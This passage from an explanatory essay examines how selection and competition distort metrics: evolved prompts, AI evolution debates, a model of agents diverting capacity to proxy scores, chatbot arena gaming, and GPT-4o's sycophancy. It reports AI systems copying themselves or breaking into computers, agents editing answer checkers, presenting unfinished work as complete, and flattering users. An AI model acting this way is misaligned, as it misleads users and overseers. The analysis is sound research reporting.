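| Fines for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The second market had no rule that favoured wrong answers. But these agents calculate more accurately when they write out the steps, and doing so uses tokens. Across all 1,751 prompts, accuracy and length had a correlation of 0.82, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits. The late prompts that agents inherited in the market with fines included instructions to double-check their calculations, while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

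Accuracy also rose in the condition without selection, by 29 percentage points, perhaps because the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but the same tendency may explain some of the improvement in the market with fines. It is therefore better to compare the final rounds, where accuracy was 94% with fines, 67% without selection and 10% with token charges. Token charges had the larger effect, and they may have had to overcome a tendency for accuracy to rise.

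Selection was also harsher in the token market. An agent there broke even at 100 tokens per answer, so the average agent was still losing about 60 units a round at the end. In eight of the ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in runs without selection. With fines, an agent broke even at 80% accuracy, and the average agent was making a comfortable profit by the last round.

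The experiment's design limits what we can conclude about real markets. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, with the model's extended reasoning switched off, and chose some of the settings after a pilot. The agents did not trade or compete for customers. Most importantly, no one in the token market checked the answers or paid more for correct ones, whereas many real buyers would notice a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten. The researchers did not test a market that charged for both mistakes and tokens, which might have balanced the two. The experiment does show that copying whatever is profitable can ruin a quality that no one set out to reduce, and that agents that know nothing about the score can still come to act in ways that improve it.

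### Is deployed AI evolving?

Pilgrim and colleagues built inheritance and bankruptcy into their simulation. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection outside the laboratory, and how dangerous that would be. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that they eventually will, and that competition will favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, accept this only conditionally. They see a grave danger if advanced AIs "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

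In a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people decide what to select and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, classes current AI development as a breeder scenario and compares it to domestication, since people set the benchmarks and decide which systems to copy.

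Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can go wrong too, because developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and so may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. Müller and his colleagues say this is not yet evolution but could make uncontrolled evolution possible, and they want regulation before that happens.

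Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders also judged animals by their appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He argues that a chatbot that seems to deceive people has nothing to gain from it, because its future copies do not depend on whether the deception works. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, observe that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone can measure it. They propose assessing whether the whole system around a model contains a working evolutionary process.

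Most of this dispute is about whether AI could escape human control. A score can fail well before that, because domestication produces the traits breeders select for and any others linked to them. People who bred pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Boudry's point about deception is also weaker when developers keep the versions users like best, since a version that misleads users into approving of it is then more likely to have successors. Pilgrim and colleagues had an equally ordinary kind of selection in mind, in which companies try different prompts, drop the ones that do badly and copy the ones that do well.

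## Whether competition corrects a bad metric

A firm that relies on a bad score should do worse than its competitors. Suppose two software companies hire programmers. One uses a puzzle test that people can cram for, while the other looks at samples of applicants' work. The second company gets better programmers for the same wages, and its software has fewer faults. Customers switch to it, and the first company has to change how it hires or close.

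This can happen even if most firms trust the score. A single firm that knows better can profit from the others' mistake by hiring good people whom the test underrates. The worse the score, the more that firm stands to gain, and the stronger its incentive to find a replacement.

Baseball is a well-known example. Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball* describes how the small-market Oakland Athletics won games by hiring players with skills that other teams undervalued, such as getting on base. Hakes and Sauer (2006), in *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis*, compared players' pay with their performance from 1999 to 2004. They found that teams had mispriced certain skills, that managers who understood the statistics had profited, and that the mispricing disappeared as this knowledge spread. But Holmes, Simmons and Berri, in *Moneyball and the Baseball Players’ Labor Market*, found no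 long-term change in how teams paid for getting on base. Audette (2020), in *A Replication and Cross-Validation of Hakes and Sauer's "An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis"*, reproduced the original result, but newer data raised doubts about how widely it applies.

The argument holds only if buyers eventually find out how good a product is, suffer if it is bad, and can go elsewhere. Baseball teams come close to meeting these conditions. They see results within months, lose money if they play badly, and can hire other players when contracts end. A purchasing department may meet none of the conditions when it signs a long contract for a chatbot that other staff will use and whose answers nobody will check.

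### Biased advisers who compete

Competition might help users even if every product is biased. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who consults AI systems from several drug companies. Each company wants patients to get better but also wants to sell its own drugs. Every sale one company gains is lost by another, so the biases cancel out and the average of the companies' aims matches the doctor's.

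Suppose the doctor tests all the systems and then uses only the best one. Any company could win her business by offering unbiased advice. If none does, each company must like the current outcome at least as much as the outcome of unbiased advice. The current outcome must then also do at least as well when judged by the average of their aims. That average is the doctor's own aim, so she is no worse off than she would be with unbiased advice.

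The result depends on the biases cancelling out. If every company gains when doctors prescribe a drug instead of exercise, any weighted average of the companies' aims still favours drugs. Competition then gives no company a reason to correct the error they share. Collina and colleagues compared language models' answers to opinion polls with people's answers, and found that a mixture of models came closer to people's views than any single model did. Differences of opinion between models therefore cancel out to some extent, but we can't infer from this whether their makers' commercial interests do too.

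The doctor also had a system that responded to her own needs. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found that if providers must treat all users alike, the market can settle in a state where their systems give users no useful information. Ruling this out requires a stronger condition on the providers' aims.

### Prices that restrain AI agents

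Market prices can also limit the pursuit of a bad score without anyone switching products. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent splits its capacity A between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. If it diverts an amount b to the score, it gets

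m × profit(A − b) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀),

where m is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep, ψ is how much the agent values the score, and b₀ sets how quickly further diversion stops paying. The agent diverts capacity until a little more would cost as much in expected profit as it adds in score.

When all agents divert more capacity from useful work, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour. They want fewer workers, so wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable. In Pinter's main example, halving useful capacity lowers output by 13% but raises the value of one more unit of useful capacity by 74%. This gives agents a reason to return to useful work.

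Shared losses weaken the restraint. In the model, diversion anywhere raises the chance of an event that destroys part of everyone's output, for example through a failure in systems that many firms use. Such an event would reduce firms' income but not the value of the agents' scores. The more likely such an event is, the less an agent gains from working for profit, and so the more it diverts.

This feedback can produce several equilibria, meaning states in which each agent's choice is best given what the others do. Pinter's example has three, with a common loss that would destroy 99% of output. The model's formulas give the following figures:

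| Capacity diverted | Chance of the common loss | Output before any loss, compared with no diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% |
| 35% | 83% | 92% |
| 87% | 99% | 66% |

Agents work for profit when they expect little diversion, because profits are then fairly safe. When they expect a lot, they pursue the score, because profits will probably vanish anyway. The state between these two is unstable, because expecting slightly more diversion leads agents to divert more still. This feedback disappears if the chance of loss is fixed, leaving only one possible equilibrium. It also disappears if a common loss reduces the value of the agents' scores as much as it reduces firms' income.

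Firms may also buy too much AI capacity. Each owner takes wages and the chance of a common loss as given. But when all owners expand, wages rise, useful work becomes less profitable and agents divert more, which makes the loss more likely. In one example, firms install 1.0 units of capacity, while 0.86 would be best for people overall.

With two sectors, the market can invest too little in AI capacity. If people need both software and devices, more AI capacity in the device sector makes devices plentiful and software relatively scarce. The price of software rises, and software agents return to useful work. In Pinter's numerical example, agents in one sector divert 61% of their capacity and those in the other only 0.25%. Slightly expanding the sector that diverts less makes people better off, both in this example and in 25 of 27 variations of it. The effect disappears if people can easily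 substitute one product for the other. A general tax on AI capacity could therefore discourage some investment that reduces diversion.

Pinter had no data on how much capacity real agents divert, and instead asked four language models, three times each, about an imaginary economy of 10,000 software firms. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, that the yearly chance of a common loss is at most 1.3%, and that there is only one equilibrium. But the low diversion figure is, in Pinter's words, "largely an input", because the models also supplied the estimates of diversion without common risk. Pinter could not verify which model versions had answered. One response gave ranges that included a combination of values with three equilibria. The estimates are therefore weak evidence that real markets are in the safer state.

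The model also assumes that agents care about profit to some extent. An agent that cared only about its score would ignore prices. Better agents never replace worse ones in the model, so it does not show whether customers would drive out agents that chase scores.

### Predictions that change their own data

Firms often respond to errors by retraining their models on new data. This works less well when the predictions affect the outcomes. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They call a model stable if retraining it on the data its use produces gives the same model.

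A model that is stable under retraining can be less accurate than one that is not. In one of their examples, people belong to two groups, and predicting a higher risk of default makes default more likely. Suppose that without predictions, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default, and that each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50% raises or lowers the true rate by a fifth of a point. Retraining settles on predictions of 75% and 25%, which match the true rates. But predictions of 83% and 17% have a lower average squared error, even though the true rates are then 77% and 23%, because the exaggeration pushes the groups further apart and makes individual outcomes easier to predict. A lender that chose models by their accuracy in use would therefore favour one that makes the riskier group default more.

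Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if ε < γ/β, where ε is how far the data move per unit of change in the model, β limits how sharply the slope of the error measure can change, and γ is the error measure's minimum curvature. For a firm that predicts an average using squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition holds if a change in the prediction moves the outcome by less than the change itself. If ε is too large, retraining may never settle.

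*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended this to several predictors that affect one another's data. For example, map apps forecast travel times that their combined recommendations help determine.

A toy case shows what difference the number of firms makes. Suppose k shops sell the same product, and each advertises in proportion to the sales it forecasts. One shop's advertising helps them all. Average sales per shop, in thousands, are

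1 + 0.3 × (the sum of all forecasts).

After each season, every shop sets its next forecast to the average it just observed. If the forecasts settle at p, then p = 1 + 0.3kp, so p = 1/(1 − 0.3k).

| Shops | Forecasts settle at | Distance from that value after each season |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | Falls by 70% |
| 2 | 2.50 | Falls by 40% |
| 3 | 10 | Falls by 10% |
| 4 | No possible value | – |

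With four shops, the formula gives −5, which is impossible for sales. Forecasts that start at 1 go to 2.2, 3.6 and 5.4, and keep rising. Narang and colleagues' general condition for retraining to settle becomes 0.3k < 1 here, which holds for three shops but not four. The outcome depends on the shops' total influence, so three shops with an influence of 0.1 each would settle at the same value as one with 0.3.

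With three shops, every forecast ends up exactly right, although sales would be only 1 if nobody made forecasts, so comparing forecasts with sales would reveal no problem. If one shop went back to 1.43, the forecast that would be right if it were the only shop, average sales would be 7.43. Its forecast would be 6 too low, while its rivals' would be only 2.57 too high, so competition on accuracy would push it back towards their forecasts.

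Predictions can also make themselves wrong, as when several map apps send drivers down the same quiet road. If each forecast lowers the outcome by 0.3 times its value, four firms have a stable value of 0.45, but they overshoot it by more each time they fully retrain. Firms that move only halfway towards the latest data reach it. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied a more general model of this kind, using the example of hedge funds that move the prices they predict. The predictions settled at a stable point if the adjustments were small enough, but for any fixed size of adjustment, they could become chaotic once the firms' combined influence was large enough.

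The same issue arises when AI models are trained on text or images produced by earlier models. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later overview of the field, reports a proof that this retraining stabilises if model-generated material makes up a small enough share of the training data.

### When better predictions serve users worse

Improving the usual score can leave users worse off, even if predictions do not change outcomes and users can switch freely. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three providers, which we can think of as music apps. Suppose 60% of listeners want pop and 40% want jazz, and each listener uses an app that recommends the genre they want.

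If the apps know nothing about individual listeners, two recommend pop and one recommends jazz. The jazz app gets 40% of the market, instead of the third it would get by also recommending pop. Each app is wrong for at least 40% of listeners, but every listener can find an app that recommends the genre they prefer.

Now suppose the apps can tell which listeners are young. Among the older half, 60% want jazz, and among the younger half, 80% want pop. A single app can now reduce its error from 40% to 30%. With three apps, older listeners still have a choice, because it is worthwhile for one app to serve the 40% who want pop. But an app that recommended jazz to younger listeners would win only 20% of them, less than the third it gets by recommending pop like its rivals. All three therefore recommend pop to younger listeners, and the younger jazz fans, who make up 10% of all listeners, have no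 app that recommends jazz to them.

In general, when there are two possible answers and m equal providers, a minority gets served only if it exceeds 1/m of the people the providers cannot tell apart. More providers therefore help, since ten would serve any minority above 10%. Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in simulations with real images, where better image-recognition networks sometimes left users with more errors when providers competed. A benchmark that tests one model at a time cannot detect this loss, which may matter if AI developers converge on similar models.

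### What separates correction from amplification

England's National Health Service tried hospital competition under two sets of rules. In the 1990s, hospitals set their own prices and competed for annual contracts, while buyers had little information about quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and quality*, found that competition shortened waiting times but raised death rates after heart attacks. They concluded that competition led hospitals to cut back on quality that buyers could not observe.

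Reforms in the 2000s fixed prices centrally and gave patients more choice of hospital. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011) found that after the reforms took effect in 2006, deaths from heart attacks fell for patients in more competitive areas. Other things changed between the two periods, so prices may not explain the whole difference. But the results suggest that competition strengthens whatever wins business, whether that is the goal or a poor substitute for it.

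Whether competition corrects a bad metric also depends on how quickly customers notice a better product. Suppose a firm that ignores a popular but misleading score has £3 million in reserve and loses £1 million a year until customers notice that its product is better. If customers take two years, the firm survives and its rivals have a reason to copy it. If they take five, the firm runs out of money after three and closes, and its failure seems to confirm that firms need the score. Lock-in can therefore persist in a market where every customer would eventually have recognised the better product.

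The harm from a bad choice also has to fall on whoever made it. Mortgage lenders could skip interviews because the buyers of their loans bore most of the losses, and in Pinter's model each firm bears only a small part of the risk that its agents create. In both cases, a firm that took more care would bear the full burden of doing so but share most of the benefit with its competitors.

Finally, competitors must make different mistakes, and their combined influence on the outcome must be limited. If all the drug companies in the doctor's example favour drugs over exercise, switching between them does not help her. If three shops' forecasts create most of the sales they predict, sales figures cannot show that the forecasts are inflated. Someone would have to estimate what sales would have been without them, for instance by withholding the forecasts and the advertising in a few randomly chosen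 towns.

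## AI leaderboards: developers, voters, customers and investors

People choosing a chatbot have hundreds of options and little time to test them, so many rely on an arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The best known started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, which is now named Arena.

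### From votes to a ranking

Counting each model's wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength π_i and assumes that i beats j with probability

π_i / (π_i + π_j).

Arena's software then finds the strengths that best fit the votes. Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 80 of 120. A's strength is 1.5 times B's, and B's is twice C's, so A is three times as strong as C and should beat it 75% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that Arena converts the strengths into scores in the same range as chess ratings. In chess, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

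The leading models are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-placed model won only 58% of votes against the 20th-placed model. Arena gives every model a unique rank and now shows beside it a range of ranks consistent with the votes.

Hays and colleagues say that consumers, investors and technology companies treat arena rankings as a credible sign of quality. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people judge billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

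Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can also test unreleased models under code names, see the results privately and receive users' conversations to help improve the models. Arena tells visitors that their votes can influence which versions companies pursue. Since July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, Arena has also ranked models using reward models trained on millions of its users' votes. The same voters' preferences can therefore affect how a company trains a model, which version it releases, where that version ranks and who pays for the next one.

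### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. In its announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta reported an arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, but attributed it to "an experimental chat version". That version, which had reached second place, was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

When users asked questions, the arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison, the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

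Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the downloadable model 15th of 101 at its release on an index that combines several benchmarks. The index covers a different set of models from the arena, so their ranks are not directly comparable. The fall from second to 32nd, however, happened within the arena's ranking, with much the same voters.

The score of 1417 may well have accurately measured how much voters liked the experimental version, but customers and investors mistook it for the score of a model they could use.

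### Choosing the best of 27

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined the extent of private testing by combining records of about two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the arena, and they began the study after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's model less often than its rivals.

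"The Leaderboard Illusion" looked for private tests by collecting contests from Chatbot Arena and asking the anonymous models who had made them. This method can misattribute a model, but it pointed to 27 versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4 and ten from Google between January and March 2025. It found none from academic laboratories. A developer testing several versions privately could keep the best one and leave the other scores unpublished.

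Rapid changes at the top of the leaderboard fit this account. An experimental Gemini model from Google took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model regained the lead a day later. Companies are unlikely to develop a new model in a week, so Singh and colleagues suspect that the companies were testing several models at once.

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores overstates quality, as in the earlier model of repeated selection. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that a developer whose models were weaker on average could overtake a stronger rival by testing several and publishing the best. They give inconsistent estimates of the gain: about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

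In a test in the real arena, two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulated gain depended on how much variation between versions the researchers had assumed. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

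A rough calculation suggests that luck alone produces a modest gain, but one large enough to change rankings. The copies' scores had margins of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of around 10. The best of 27 equally good versions would then score about 20 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points from 50 tests implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible with more votes. When four models are within 17 points of each other, a gain of 11 points can move a model up several places.

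New votes remove the effect of luck, as LMArena says, but they don't correct for preferences that voters share. If a developer tries 27 styles of answer and keeps the one voters like best, new voters will like it too, whether or not its answers are more accurate. A second set of votes is therefore a poor check on the first, just as AI judges that make the same mistakes are poor checks on each other. LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best models, which is true to the extent that voters prefer better answers.

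### Training on the arena's questions

A test can remain useful for ranking models even after heavy reuse. For years, researchers around the world chose image-recognition models by their scores on the same few sets of pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new pictures in the same way as the old ones. On ImageNet, the best-known test, accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures, but models that did better on the old pictures also did better on the new ones. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures and found little evidence that years of competition had made the ranking less reliable.

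Language models face an additional problem called contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data. An arena should be less vulnerable because visitors keep asking new questions, but some questions recur, so a developer with one month's questions can partly prepare for the next month's. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions their models received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January, or 9% counting very similar questions.

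Developers had unequal access to these questions, and a company that tests more private versions sees more of them. The researchers estimate that OpenAI's models took part in 20.4% of contests and Google's in 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together accounted for 8.9%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of all contests, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka.

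LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that open models account for 40.9% of contests. The disagreement over open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues put models that people can download but that are not fully open source in a separate category, which accounts for 29.7% of contests. Including that category brings their total for open models to 38.6%.

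Singh and colleagues measured how much training on arena questions helps a model. They trained three copies of a small model with different proportions of arena data, then tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 arena questions on which an AI judge compares two models' answers, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from the arena | Win rate on ArenaHard against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
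|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled without any improvement on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. MMLU is a narrow check, though, since a model could have become better at conversation without learning more facts. LMArena objected that no human had voted on these answers, so the result does not show what would happen in the arena. Singh and colleagues defend the test by citing its 98.6% correlation with the arena's human rankings. But that correlation comes from ordinary models and may be weaker among models trained on arena questions. The experiment shows that such training can greatly raise a related score, but its effect on human votes remains uncertain.

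### When the contestants change

The prediction that A would beat C is reliable only if voters judge all three models on similar questions. If voters mostly compared A with B on mathematics and B with C on poetry, B's results provide little evidence about how A compares with C.

The share of Arena's questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps its old results but can't compete on the new questions.

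The researchers simulated 2,000 contests among four models, switching halfway through from mostly one type of task to mostly another. Retiring one model at that point changed the order of all four. If retirements split the models into groups that have never been compared, directly or through common opponents, the votes provide no basis for ranking one group against the other.

Visitors can also distort the ranking on purpose. Singh and colleagues cite studies in which people identified which anonymous model had written an answer and voted for the model they wanted to promote.

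### What the arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked the arena to publish the score of every version it tested and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Willison wanted a note beside each leading model giving the number of versions its developer had tried and their scores. The note would help readers judge how strongly the developer had already selected on the score they were using to choose a model.

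The arena did not adopt either proposal. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) stated that all developers may test several versions, so smaller companies could at least learn of the option. The October 2026 rules still allow this, and the developer receives the results privately.

Other changes dealt with errors in the ranking. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, from September 2025 Arena labelled a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people had voted on the released version. It also began to remove votes from users with statistically unusual patterns and to list all retired models publicly. In May 2026 it adjusted a new type of vote to correct for voters' tendency to prefer the answer on the left.

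Developers who show a model to the public early must now confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. If it differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This rule would have prevented the confusion over Llama 4, but Meta could still have released the version that voters liked best.

### Why copies pay

A developer can also benefit from luck without private testing, by publicly entering the same model several times. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, it owns five of the 14 models and its chance rises to 36%.

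Hays and colleagues examined when submitting copies of a model helps its developer. Each copy receives its own votes, which gives the developer another chance at a high score through luck. But the copy also competes against every other model, which may help or hurt the developer. They proved that this side effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair. A developer then gains by copying any model that has a real but uncertain chance of coming first in a ranking the developer cares about. With unlimited votes, luck would not affect the ranking and copies would be useless.

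To estimate the gain, the researchers took Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true strengths and simulated new votes. With a single extra copy, some models rose about eight places on average in specialised rankings, such as those for coding and expert questions, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes. Gains were much smaller in the main text ranking, which has more votes. They were also small for the very best and worst models, because fewer rivals have scores close to theirs.

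### You-Rank-We-Rank

Arena could look for copies and ban them, but developers could disguise them with small changes. Hays and colleagues propose a system called You-Rank-We-Rank, which does not require Arena to identify copies. Each developer ranks its own models. Arena calculates scores as usual, but if a model outscores one that its developer ranked higher, Arena lowers the first model's score.

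For example, a developer enters two identical copies and ranks the left-hand one first:

| Scores from the votes (left copy, right copy) | Final scores | Best final score |
|---|---|---|
| 1069, 1052 | 1069, 1052 | 1069 |
| 1052, 1069 | 1052, 1052 | 1052 |

The best final score is always the left copy's, so the right copy doesn't give the developer a second chance. To benefit, the developer would have to know in advance which copy would be lucky.

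In the theoretical model, a developer's payoff is the share of the rankings it cares about that it tops, weighted by their importance. Entering each distinct model once is approximately the best strategy, because for any small amount ε, if there are enough models and enough votes per pair, no other choice of entries can raise this payoff by more than ε. The bound on the remaining gain has one part that shrinks as the number of models grows and another that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes halves the second part. In the simulations, extra copies brought almost no gain on average, although a few models rose by up to two places.

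If developers rank their models honestly, the system also never increases the largest error in the scores. It needs honest and reasonably well-informed rankings, but in the simulations it still improved accuracy unless developers' rankings were badly wrong.

Developers may have a reason to misreport which of their models is better. Suppose a company has a closed model that is slightly better than its downloadable one. Only the downloadable model has a chance of winning a ranking, the one limited to downloadable models. If the company honestly puts the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will also lower the downloadable model's score. Hays and colleagues show that the company would have no such reason to misreport if Arena applied the rule separately within each ranking. The same model could then have different scores in different rankings, which might confuse users.

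The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes voters correctly, that every pair of models gets the same number of votes, and that developers enter everything at once. In practice, developers enter models one at a time. A developer could enter a copy, see how it does, then enter another and rank it above all the earlier ones, repeating this until one scores well by chance. Hays and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which matters because Arena adds new models almost every day.

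You-Rank-We-Rank also defines quality as what voters prefer. If Meta had entered 27 versions with different styles, they would have been distinct models, and a ranking based on honest internal tests could have put the most popular one first. The system therefore still rewards developers for pleasing voters, although it removes the reward for extra luck.

### More rivals with different strengths

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) found that models whose developers compete for the same score have become closer in overall performance but have kept some of their differences.

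In one theoretical model, developers divide investment between abilities such as mathematics and coding to win more comparisons. Developers who are good at improving the same abilities tend to build similar AI models. A developer with an advantage in one area may specialise in it, even though the ranking gives everyone the same incentives.

The researchers then examined Arena's scores for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. From July 2024, the gap between the first and tenth models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. Developers' new models improved most where the developers had been furthest behind, and each extra 10 points behind the leader was associated with 4.8 points more improvement.

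Raman and colleagues compared developers' relative strengths by subtracting each developer's overall level and each category's average from the scores. If a developer is 20 points above average overall and 35 above average in coding, it has a relative strength of 15 points in coding. In 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category, the relative strength was either positive in every quarter or negative in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was always relatively strong in creative writing. The differences grew at first and later shrank.

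Customers also spread their choices more widely. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the effective number of developers in use (a measure that counts large shares more heavily) grew 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026. Willison reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, suggested ranking models by OpenRouter usage, because these customers have real tasks and a reason to choose well. However, one very large customer could distort such a ranking, and developers who cared about it would have a reason to inflate their models' usage.

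These findings are evidence against the fear that a shared ranking makes all models interchangeable. They are weaker evidence about whether it makes every model worse in the same way. If all developers trained their models to write the long, formatted answers that voters like, the researchers' method would remove most of this change as part of the average. The findings also don't show whether leaderboards caused the patterns, because competition and technology developed together.

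A ranking is also easier to disturb when many models have similar scores. In simulations by Hays and colleagues, models with many close rivals gained the most from copies. As the gaps between scores shrink, the same amount of luck moves a model past more competitors, unless the number of votes also grows.

### Models that cheat during the test

Like people, an AI agent can game a test to raise its score, for instance by changing the program that checks its answers instead of solving the problem.

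Cheating muddles a ranking when some agents cheat much more than others, as with the people in Frankel and Kartik's model. Suppose two agents can each solve half the tasks in a benchmark. On the other half, one cheats successfully 10% of the time and the other 60%. If nobody checks for cheating, they score 55% and 80%, but a customer who buys the second gets no better work. A company that compares agents by the share of tests they pass therefore needs to know how they passed them.

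Arena now measures some of this behaviour in real use. In October 2026 it introduced an Alignment Index, which tracks whether agents take unauthorised actions, make false attributions or deceptively present work as complete.

### Scoring agents at work

Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked agents by what happens while they work for its users. One of its measures, steerability, originally recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction. Models that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to pass, and a model that got things right the first time earned no credit. In September, Arena changed the formula to count every turn it could judge. In October, it corrected a similar fault in its measure of how well agents use the command line, which had included only sessions where something went wrong. Anyone who had trained or chosen agents by the old scores would have rewarded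 recovering from mistakes over avoiding them.

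## User approval as the target of training, product choice and the market

Arena's voters judge answers from models they may never use again. Companies that run chatbots also measure approval among their own users, and use it to train a model, decide whether to release it and predict what it will earn. A mistake missed at one stage could still be caught at a later one.

### Five chances to notice a mistake

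Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her job and open a café, but her plan includes no money for rent. One answer praises her courage and suggests names for the café, while another points out the missing rent.

During training, paid raters choose between answers like these. They have no stake in the café, so flattery of its owner should influence them less. But a rater with only a few minutes for each pair may never check the plan, and the encouraging answer is more pleasant to read.

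Once a version is in use, people can give its answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Users know things that raters don't, such as whether the code ran when they tried it. But the café owner presses the button just after reading the answer, months before the rent is due.

Before releasing a new version to everyone, a company can run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the current one. Like retraining on users' ratings, this can reveal mistakes in predicting approval, but not that users approve of the wrong thing.

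User retention can reflect consequences that appear too late to affect a thumbs-up. By the time the café owner's subscription is due for renewal, she may have signed a lease and run out of money. But she will leave only if she connects this with the chatbot's answer. She may instead blame the landlord and still think well of the chatbot because it encouraged her.

Revenue comes last and combines the decisions of everyone who stayed or left. It also depends on prices, advertising and rivals' products, so a small loss caused by flattery would be hard to detect. If an employer pays for the chatbot, the manager who renews the contract may look at how often staff use it, which is another measure of user approval.

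### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and by the following Monday it was withdrawing the update. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call such behaviour sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

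OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. The company had wanted to improve the model's default personality and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

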